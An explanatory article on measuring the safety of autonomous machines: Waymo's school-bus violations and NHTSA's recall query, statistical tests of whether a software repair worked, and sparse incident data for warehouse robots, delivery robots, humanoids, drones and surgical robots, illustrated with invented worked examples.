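A Waymo spokesperson quoted in Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) said the company believed its November updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers". But a district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* said that on 1 December a car passed an Austin bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. That month the district lent Waymo seven buses for four hours of testing with two cars. An official quoted in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* said "another two or three violations" followed.

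The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the clearest account of an event after the fix in the preliminary findings of *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

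The NTSB is also investigating an event on 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006. NHTSA said that most of the incidents identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo completed the remedy. It will use the query to assess whether the remedy was adequate and to look for the causes of the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

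Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA's list of investigations, with entries up to 19 November, still shows the query as open. Such queries are fairly common. NHTSA opened three within two weeks that autumn, including one on a Ford software update meant to stop rear-view cameras from freezing.

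### What a majority after the fix means

It is tempting to conclude from NHTSA's statement that the repair did nothing. But a count of incidents needs a denominator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet had ten incidents in 2 million miles before a repair and 15 in 10 million miles after it:

| | Incidents | Miles | Incidents per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 10 | 2 million | 5 |
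| After the repair | 15 | 10 million | 1.5 |

Ten of the 25 incidents happened in the 2 million miles before the repair and 15 happened after it, but the rate per mile fell by 70%. If the true rate had stayed the same, ten or more of the 25 would have happened before the repair only about 0.5% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the improvement.

Waymo's real figures could look like this. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and about 35 school weeks passed between the repair and the recall query. If the cars met as many school buses per school week in both periods, and nearly all the earlier incidents fell within those nine weeks, a majority of incidents after the repair is compatible with a fall in the rate of up to about 74%, or with no fall at all. Outsiders can't tell which because, as Bot Mutiny points out, NHTSA's summary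 marks the total count as confidential.

Miles are a poor measure of exposure to stopped school buses, as they are for lane closures. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and the exact software version in each incident. With both, an analyst could calculate failures per encounter for each version.

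The 19 violations in the Austin school district ran from 19 August to 14 November 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, so all of them happened before the software update was fully installed. Even the five that followed Waymo's letter may have involved cars that didn't have the update yet. News reports that give the figure of 19 next to NHTSA's statement about a majority can make readers think the 19 came after the fix.

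Austin had 19 cases, but Waymo linked only 12 citations from all cities to the fault, so at least seven of Austin's cases are missing from Waymo's count. Some may not have led to a citation, and others may have had a different cause. If there were several causes, fully fixing one could still leave children at risk.

The January event supports this explanation. The car stopped correctly and then followed a wrong answer from a person. Correcting the car's priorities would not necessarily prevent that error. Suppose only two of the 15 later incidents in the invented example had the original cause. The rate of incidents from that cause would have fallen by 96%, from 5 to 0.2 per million miles. The other 13 would be evidence of problems the repair did not address.

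Whether the incidents refute a claim therefore depends on the exact claim. Any recurrence refutes a claim that the cars no longer pass stopped school buses. A recurrence with the old cause would also refute the recall report's statement that the software no longer prioritizes keeping out of the way over staying stopped. Many incidents could still be consistent with a claim that the rate fell, or with Waymo's claim to do better than human drivers. Waymo's claim may well be true, given how many human drivers passed the bus in January, but the company has not published the comparison.

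Waymo's claim of no citations since March is better evidence than it may seem. Its cars received 12 citations linked to the fault in about seven weeks of autumn 2025, or 1.7 a week. At that rate, they would have received about 34 more in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November 2026. By the rule of three, zero citations in 20 weeks gives a 95% upper bound of 0.15 a week, at least 91% below the earlier rate.

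This assumes that districts kept filming and ticketing as before, and that Waymo received every ticket. Citations also cover only some of the incidents, and the first known incident did not lead to one. If Waymo's statement is correct, then most likely the November 2025 repair was incomplete and later changes helped much more. The query may confirm this, because NHTSA can ask for the cause of each incident and the dates of later software changes.

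### Testing a repair statistically

Suppose a company counts 12 failures before a repair and four after it, over the same number of encounters with school buses. If the repair had no effect, each of the 16 failures would be equally likely to fall in either period, like a coin toss. The chance of four or fewer in the second period would be

(1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820)/65,536 ≈ 3.8%,

where the numbers in brackets count the ways in which zero, one, two, three or four of the 16 failures could fall there. This is a one-sided test, which suits a repair that could only help. If the repair might also have made things worse, the two-sided figure of 7.7% is the fairer one.

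The best estimate is that the failure rate fell by two-thirds, but the 95% interval runs from a 92% reduction to a 10% increase. The test can also miss a real improvement. If a repair halved the failure rate, from an average of 12 failures to six, there would be only about a 29% chance of seeing four or fewer, so a result that isn't statistically significant is poor evidence that a repair failed.

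Companies usually start a repair after an unusually bad period, which can make even a useless repair look effective. Suppose a fleet's true average stays at eight failures a month. About one month in nine will have 12 or more, and the company may respond by installing a repair that does nothing. The next month has about a 10% chance of four or fewer failures. A standard test comparing 12 failures with four would put the chance of so large a drop at only 3.8%, because it ignores that the bad month prompted the repair. Analysts can avoid this problem by leaving out that month and using a longer baseline.

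The most reliable way to check a fix is to run the old and new versions side by side, as with any other update. This is hard to justify when the fault endangers children, but installing the repair in stages gives some of the same information at no extra risk.

As with near misses, a change in the count may partly reflect a change in reporting, for example after a news story about the buses. If people in the invented mileage example had noticed only half the failures before the repair but all of them afterward, there would have been 20 earlier failures rather than ten, and the rate would have fallen by 85% rather than 70%. A repair can also seem more effective than it is if people lose interest in reporting failures or schools close for the summer.

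### When to close a corrective action

Closing a corrective action means declaring that the defeater no longer counts against the safety case. For the school buses, a demanding but practical set of conditions would be:

- The old software reproduces each recorded failure in simulation, and the new software does not, including when analysts vary the position of the bus and the timing of its lights.
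- Analysts have assigned a cause to every known incident, and each cause has its own repair or its own open entry.
- The cars have passed a number of stopped school buses that the company set in advance, with no more failures than it allowed in advance.
- The company has compared its own list of failures with an outside list, such as the one from Austin's bus cameras.
- The repair has not caused a new problem, such as cars that stay behind a broken-down bus and block an ambulance.

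The first condition tests the known cause directly, but it depends on the simulator's accuracy. A car that passes in simulation may still fail when a real bus has lights that the simulator doesn't reproduce. Tests with real buses reduce this risk, but they are usually too small to measure a failure rate. If two cars had each completed one trial a minute for four hours, they would have completed 480 trials. With a failure rate of one in 500, there would still be about a 38% chance of seeing no failures.

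The third condition requires far more encounters, but a large fleet collects them quickly. Suppose the company wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars fail at most once in 10,000 encounters. It needs 30,000 encounters with no failures, or about 47,000 with one. If 3,000 cars each pass one stopped school bus per school day, 30,000 encounters take two weeks. If the true rate were one failure in 5,000, the fleet would average six failures in those two weeks and would almost certainly not pass. These figures are all made up, but a company can look up its own. Waymo could therefore have known within weeks, rather than a year later, whether its November repair met such a target, provided that its cars or its analysts could recognise every failure.

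A company can estimate how many failures its logs miss by comparing them with an outside list. If Austin's cameras filmed ten failures and the company's logs contain eight of them, the logs probably miss about a fifth of all failures, and the company should divide its own count by 0.8 to estimate the total.

The safety case also needs more new text than the repair itself might suggest. The claim that the car stays stopped for a school bus should now include a failure rate and a unit of exposure. The argument that release tests are adequate should include an explanation of why they missed the effect of new predictions on an old feature. After the January event, the safety case also needs a claim about how often remote workers answer correctly, and a decision about whether one person's answer should be enough to move a car past flashing lights.

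A company can't leave this work to investigators. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, written when the inquiry began, safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. The fleet will have run many software versions by then. Because the software keeps changing, the monitor should also keep running after the company closes the entry. One more failure from the same cause should reopen the entry, since the company would have closed it on the ground that the cause was gone.

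## Robots, drones and medical devices with little data

A fleet of 3,000 driverless cars might pass 30,000 stopped school buses in two weeks. If fifty warehouse robots each met a comparable hazard once a day, they would need 600 days to reach the same number of encounters, and by then their owner would probably have changed the software, the layout or the task. Most fleets outside road transport are about this small, and hardly anyone publishes how long the machines run or how often people are near them.

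The law doesn't fill this gap. These are the main reporting duties:

| Machine | Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Machine operating time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace robots, US | Workplace safety rules | Deaths; hospital admissions, amputations and lost eyes | 8 hours for a death, 24 hours for the rest | No |
| Workplace robots, EU | Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Machines that present a risk | Immediately | No |
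| Small drones, US | Part 107 of the aviation rules | Serious injury, loss of consciousness, or over $500 of damage to other property | 10 days | No |
| Surgical robots, US | Medical device reporting rules | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either | 30 days for manufacturers (5 working days if urgent action is needed); 10 working days for hospitals, which needn't report malfunctions | No |

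The EU Machinery Regulation will at least improve the records. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, including some that use machine learning, must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. The log of safety software versions must go back five years. Authorities can demand these records to check that a machine complies, but manufacturers don't have to publish them.

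### Industrial and warehouse robots

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, publishes the severe injury reports that employers send it. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identifies 77 robot accidents in the reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54 accidents, which resulted in 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which resulted in 27 injuries, mainly fractured legs and feet. A firm buying mobile robots can use these findings to decide which hazards to examine first.

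The reports are not enough to calculate an accident rate. Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*, a law firm's summary, cites an estimate of over 310,000 industrial robots in American factories. Fifty-four accidents in eight years would then be one a year for every 46,000 robots. But the reports cover only the roughly half of states where federal OSHA enforces the rules, and they leave out injuries that needed only stitches. Many of the robots also stand behind fences, so the average is of little use for judging a robot that works without one. The estimate doesn't include mobile robots, so it can't be used to calculate even a rough rate from their 23 accidents.

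Even deaths are hard to count. Orr & Reno cite government research that found 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. A later search that ran to 2017 found only 41, presumably because it defined such deaths more narrowly.

Insurance claims include milder injuries. According to *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020*, 75.7% of claims involved robotic arms that share a workspace with people. Whether this means the arms are more dangerous than other robots depends on how much time people spent near each. The arms' injury rate would be about three times that of other robots if they accounted for half of that time, but about a third if they accounted for 90%. The study calls for research to identify high-risk exposures, which would require records of exposure.

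Robots can also raise or lower injury rates without touching anyone, and a count of collisions with robots would miss these changes. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiran Ravindran, compares Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Those with robots had about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones. One plausible reason is that robots take over some heavy work while the remaining workers repeat the same movements faster.

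### Robot-hours and worker-hours

Suppose a warehouse has 50 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year, and nobody is hurt in the first year. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on their injury rate is

3/(50 × 4,000) = 3 per 200,000 robot-hours.

American injury statistics use the same base of 200,000 hours, which is the total for 100 people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year. Warehouses have recently recorded roughly five injuries and illnesses per 200,000 worker-hours. The robots' figure of three is lower, but that does not by itself show that they are safer than ordinary warehouse work.

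The two figures measure different things. The five are injuries to workers from every cause, including lifting and falls, for each hour that a worker was there to be hurt. The three are injuries that robots cause, for each hour that a robot was running, possibly in an empty aisle at night. To compare them, the firm has to convert the bound to worker-hours, and the answer depends on how many people work there:

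| Workers | Worker-hours in the year | Upper bound on injuries caused by robots, per 200,000 worker-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40,000 | 15 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 3 |
| 400 | 800,000 | 0.75 |

With 100 workers, a year without a robot-caused injury is consistent with robots adding three injuries a year to the usual five, an increase of 60%. The firm would need six such years to show that robots add no more than half an injury a year.

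Worker-hours are still a crude measure, because they include office staff, who are hardly exposed to the robots. If a person is within a robot's reach for 5% of its running time, the 200,000 robot-hours contain only 10,000 hours of exposure, and the bound is 60 injuries per 200,000 hours of exposure. This figure is the relevant one for a picker who works beside the robots all day. The robots' scanners could log these shared hours, and the logs would also show whether a new layout brings people and robots closer together.

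### Pavement robots and humanoids

Public data on delivery robots covers usage but not incidents, the opposite of American crash reports, which lack mileage. Starship Technologies, one of the largest operators, said in October 2025 that its robots had made more than nine million deliveries, but it publishes no count of injuries. In September 2024 one of its robots knocked down an employee of Arizona State University. The public learned of it from a police report that the news site 404 Media obtained.

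Outsiders can watch the robots instead. Steven Gehrke and colleagues filmed them on another Arizona campus for *Observed sidewalk autonomous delivery robot interactions with pedestrians and bicyclists* (2023), and measured the time between one party leaving a spot and the other reaching it. This gives an independent record of close passes and the number of encounters. But nobody has shown how often close passes with a slow robot lead to an injury, and students who meet the robots every day may react differently from an elderly person who has never seen one.

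Humanoid robots have even less of a record. Figure AI, an American manufacturer, reported in November 2025 that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Even if they hurt nobody, the upper bound would be

3/1,250 × 200,000 = 480 injuries per 200,000 robot-hours.

If the robots worked apart from people, the hours provide almost no evidence about injuries.

Experience with other machines may not carry over to humanoids. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots controlled by learned models, warns against presuming that evidence from one robot body, set of tasks or configuration is still valid after a material change. It also points out that stopping can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. Cutting the power usually makes a wheeled robot safer, but a 60 kg humanoid that loses power may fall on someone.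 A humanoid's safety case therefore needs a claim about how it falls or lowers itself, and a factory arm's record contains no evidence for that.

No US federal rule requires regular injury reports for pavement robots, though a city can make them a condition of a permit. A humanoid robot sold for the home is a consumer product, so its manufacturer must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard.

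### Drones that fly over people

The FAA receives accident reports from drone operators but no matching total of flight hours, so it has relied mainly on limits and tests applied before a drone enters service. Its rules for small drones that fly over people have four categories, as summarised by the aviation lawyers at Rupprecht Law. Category 1 drones weigh less than 250 grams. Category 2 limits the energy of an impact to 11 foot-pounds, and Category 3 limits it to 25. Category 4 has no such limit, but the drone needs a certificate based on its reliability.

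Wing, a delivery company, needs that kind of approval. Its Hummingbird drone weighs about 15 pounds and has about 3,100 foot-pounds of kinetic energy at its top speed of 68 knots. That is over 100 times the Category 3 limit, though a person hit by the drone wouldn't absorb all of it. Since the drone can't be made harmless, crashes have to be very rare.

To show this, a manufacturer can use the FAA's "durability and reliability" process, which the FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* calls the first of its kind worldwide. The manufacturer flies an agreed number of hours without a failure, and the FAA accepts those hours as evidence for a certificate. Regulators rarely base approval so directly on hours. However, the hours come from a test programme, not from deliveries to customers.

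The process is open only to drones that the FAA considers low-risk. They must have no more than 25,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy, stay below 400 feet, avoid open-air crowds and known icing, and have at least one pilot for every 20 aircraft. The criteria for the Hummingbird, in the Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024), disqualify a test programme if the drone crashes, goes out of control, leaves its permitted area or makes an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area. Tests must cover the whole range of weights, winds, temperatures and routes, including the worst combinations. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020) also requires manufacturers to use at least three aircraft and keep their hardware and software unchanged throughout.

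**From people on the ground to flight hours.** The FAA first based the required testing on the population density below. The arithmetic behind such a rule is simple:

people hit per flight hour = crashes per hour × area hit × people per unit of area.

In a hypothetical case, a falling drone sweeps 5 square metres, each square kilometre has 1,000 people, all outdoors, and the regulator accepts one person hit per million flight hours. Each crash then hits 0.005 people on average, so the drone may crash at most once in 5,000 hours. To show this by the rule of three, the manufacturer has to fly 15,000 hours without a crash, which takes three aircraft 500 days at ten hours a day each. Over countryside with 100 people per square kilometre, 1,500 hours would be enough.

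The FAA has since changed the basis from population density to the limits prescribed for the drone's operating environment, as the Federal Register (2022) records for an Amazon drone. The Hummingbird criteria give no number of hours or maximum failure rate. The FAA agrees the details with the manufacturer, based on the reliability level the manufacturer proposes. ALPA, the American pilots' union, wanted a numerical limit and suggested one failure per billion flight hours. Testing alone could not demonstrate that, since it would take 3 billion hours without a failure. But without a published figure, outsiders can't tell how reliable a certified drone has proved to be.

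The size of the fleet also matters. If a fleet of drones that crash once in 5,000 hours flew 500,000 hours a year, it would have 100 crashes a year and hit someone every two years. The certificate would be as valid as it was for the first ten drones, but a town might not accept that many accidents.

The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, objected that one failure shouldn't automatically restart the count of hours. The FAA replied that a failure may require no extra hours, some extra hours, or a restart from zero, depending on how much the manufacturer has to redesign. This is reasonable because a redesigned drone is a different machine. If the design doesn't change, one failure raises the 3 in the rule of three to 4.7, so the manufacturer needs 58% more hours in total than it would with no failures.

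Letting a manufacturer restart a failed test without redesigning the drone would be too lenient. A drone that crashes exactly as often as the limit allows has a 5% chance of passing a test based on the rule of three. With ten attempts, its chance of passing at least once would be 40%. The FAA guards against this by requiring the test report to include every flight an aircraft makes after its testing begins.

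ASTM's minimum for many extreme conditions, such as the highest temperature or flying at night, is three flights, so most of the evidence comes from milder conditions. Three flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% per flight. In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 drones crashed within minutes of each other during tests in light rain in Oregon. Bloomberg reported, from federal investigators' records, that faulty laser readings had caused the software to register the drones as landed and cut the motors. Both crashes had the same cause, which more hours of flying in dry weather would not have revealed.

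The manufacturer also has to cause failures on purpose. ASTM's list includes disabling a motor, cutting the radio link and blocking satellite navigation at critical moments. These tests show what the drone does after a failure, but not how often failures will happen.

The certification process has been slow. ASSURE, a group of universities that works with the FAA, followed several manufacturers for 23 months for its report *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022). The first estimate for the whole process was 90 days, but after two and a half years only a few companies had reached flight testing, and some applicants had dropped out. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA grants type certificate for Airobotics emergency response and data collection drone*, Airobotics was only the second company to get a drone through the process,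 after four years of work.

A proposed rule, Part 108, may make this route less important. It would cover routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. Manufacturers would demonstrate airworthiness themselves instead of obtaining a type certificate, according to the drone software company AirData. The proposal sorts flights over people into five categories, with more restrictions where the population is denser, according to Autonomy Global's *Introducing The FAA’s BVLOS NPRM to Unleash U.S. Drone Dominance*. It also requires reporting and record-keeping, which would matter more if the FAA examined each design less closely beforehand. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reported that the final rule was due by 7 December 2026 but was still under White House review on 3 December.

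### Surgical robots

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects incident reports on surgical robots in a large public database called MAUDE. Surgical robots also have a better denominator for calculating incident rates than other robots, because the main manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, publishes how many operations its machines perform (about 2.7 million in 2024).

Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016) analysed these reports from 2000 to 2013 in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* and found 10,624 events, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. In some of these, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient, or electricity arced from an instrument. From 2007, the rate of deaths and injuries stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations. Heart, chest, head and neck surgery had about twice as many injuries, deaths and switches to conventional surgery per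 operation as gynaecology and urology, where surgeons use robots most.

The rate is too uncertain to put in a safety case as it stands. If hospitals and manufacturers reported only a tenth of the harm, the true rate would be one in 120. Michol Cooper and colleagues found cases in news stories and court records that had reached the FDA late or not at all. Lawsuits and publicity can also prompt a wave of reports about old incidents. The FDA warns against using the database to calculate or compare rates.

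A report also doesn't establish that the robot caused the harm. A surgeon controls the instruments, so the data measure the surgeon and the machine together, as miles driven under human supervision do for cars. Conventional surgery provides no matching benchmark, because a surgeon whose hand slips has no device malfunction to report.

Clinical trials provide a fair comparison, but only for common problems. The ROLARR trial randomly assigned 471 patients with rectal cancer to robotic or conventional keyhole surgery. Surgeons had to switch to open surgery in 8.1% of the robotic operations and 12.2% of the conventional ones, a difference that could have been due to chance. At one reported death or injury per 1,200 operations, the robotic half of the trial would be expected to have about 0.2 such events, too few to compare. Hospitals would learn more from a registry that recorded the type, software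 version and outcome of every robotic operation, including the uneventful ones. Manufacturers, who must already keep their risk estimates up to date under ISO 14971, could then calculate the rate of deaths and injuries for each kind of surgery.

### Getting more from small fleets

**Pooling across operators.** If ten warehouses each log 200,000 robot-hours without an injury, pooling their 2 million hours lowers the 95% upper bound on the injury rate from 3 to 0.3 per 200,000 hours. But the pooled bound applies only to the average of the ten. If one warehouse had a rate of 3 and the other nine had a rate of zero, there would be a 5% chance that none of them recorded an injury in those hours. To apply the pooled figure to a single site, its operator has to show that the site resembles the others in layout, speed, training and software.

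Pooling also assumes that operators decide whether to share before seeing their results. Suppose 20 warehouses each log 200,000 hours a year and average one injury. About seven will have a year without injuries by chance. If only those seven publish, their data will show 1.4 million hours without an injury and an upper bound of 0.43 injuries per 200,000 hours, less than half the true rate. Operators should therefore commit to sharing before the year begins. An insurer could run the pool, since it already receives claims from many employers and could ask for robot-hours and shared hours when policies are renewed.

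**Similar machines.** A manufacturer may have years of data from an older model. Suppose that model caused ten injuries in 5 million hours. If the operator of the 50 new robots counts those hours in full, the upper bound on the new robots' injury rate falls from 3 to 0.65 per 200,000 hours. If each old hour counts as a tenth of a new one, and each old injury as a tenth of an injury, the bound is about 1.4. The operator has to justify the weight, as with data from an old software version.

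This is harder for robots than for cars because the same robot can do very different jobs. At a workshop on inspection robots described in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025), British regulators listed the reuse of robots for tasks beyond their original safety limits among the main difficulties, along with a lack of established benchmarks. Years of photographing pipes without an incident show that a robot's wheels and battery are reliable, but they provide little evidence that it could safely turn valves if its owner added an arm.

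**Near misses.** A firm's fifty robots may injure nobody for years but brake hard for a person several times a week. To use these near misses as evidence about injuries, the firm would need to know how often such events lead to one, as with failures to yield, and a small fleet can't measure that ratio. The firm can still use near misses to detect changes and find hazards, which requires much weaker assumptions.

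**Limits on speed and force.** A firm can also change the claim, so that it depends less on how often the robot hits people. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people, limits the force of a contact for each part of the body. Engineers convert the force into a maximum speed with

v = F/√(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂.

Here F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the body part and the moving part of the robot. For a brief blow to the chest, F is 280 newtons, k is 25,000 newtons per metre and m₁ is 40 kg. An arm with a moving mass of 10 kg may therefore travel at up to 0.63 metres per second, and an arm with a moving mass of 40 kg at up to 0.40 metres per second.

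The operator now has to show that the arm stays below its speed limit whenever someone is within reach, rather than that contact is extremely rare. This doesn't require injury statistics, and a small fleet can collect plenty of data on it. The robots can log their speed many times a second. Engineers can also stage 3,000 approaches with a dummy, and if the arm slows down every time, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is one in 1,000.

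The argument assumes that the contact is blunt, that the person can move away, and that they are no more fragile than the adults for whom the limits were set. If the arm traps someone against a wall, the permitted force on the chest is half as high. The calculation does not apply if the gripper is holding a knife, a heavy box slips out of it, or a humanoid falls over.

The speed limit must also hold when the learned software makes a mistake. The regulators at the British workshop wanted tests to show that a robot's safety system is independent of its AI. In one workshop example, a robot that inspects radioactive rooms has a separate safety program that detects and corrects violations. Engineers can verify that program mathematically. A speed limiter would not be independent if it shared a camera with the main software, as the grocery robot's monitor does.
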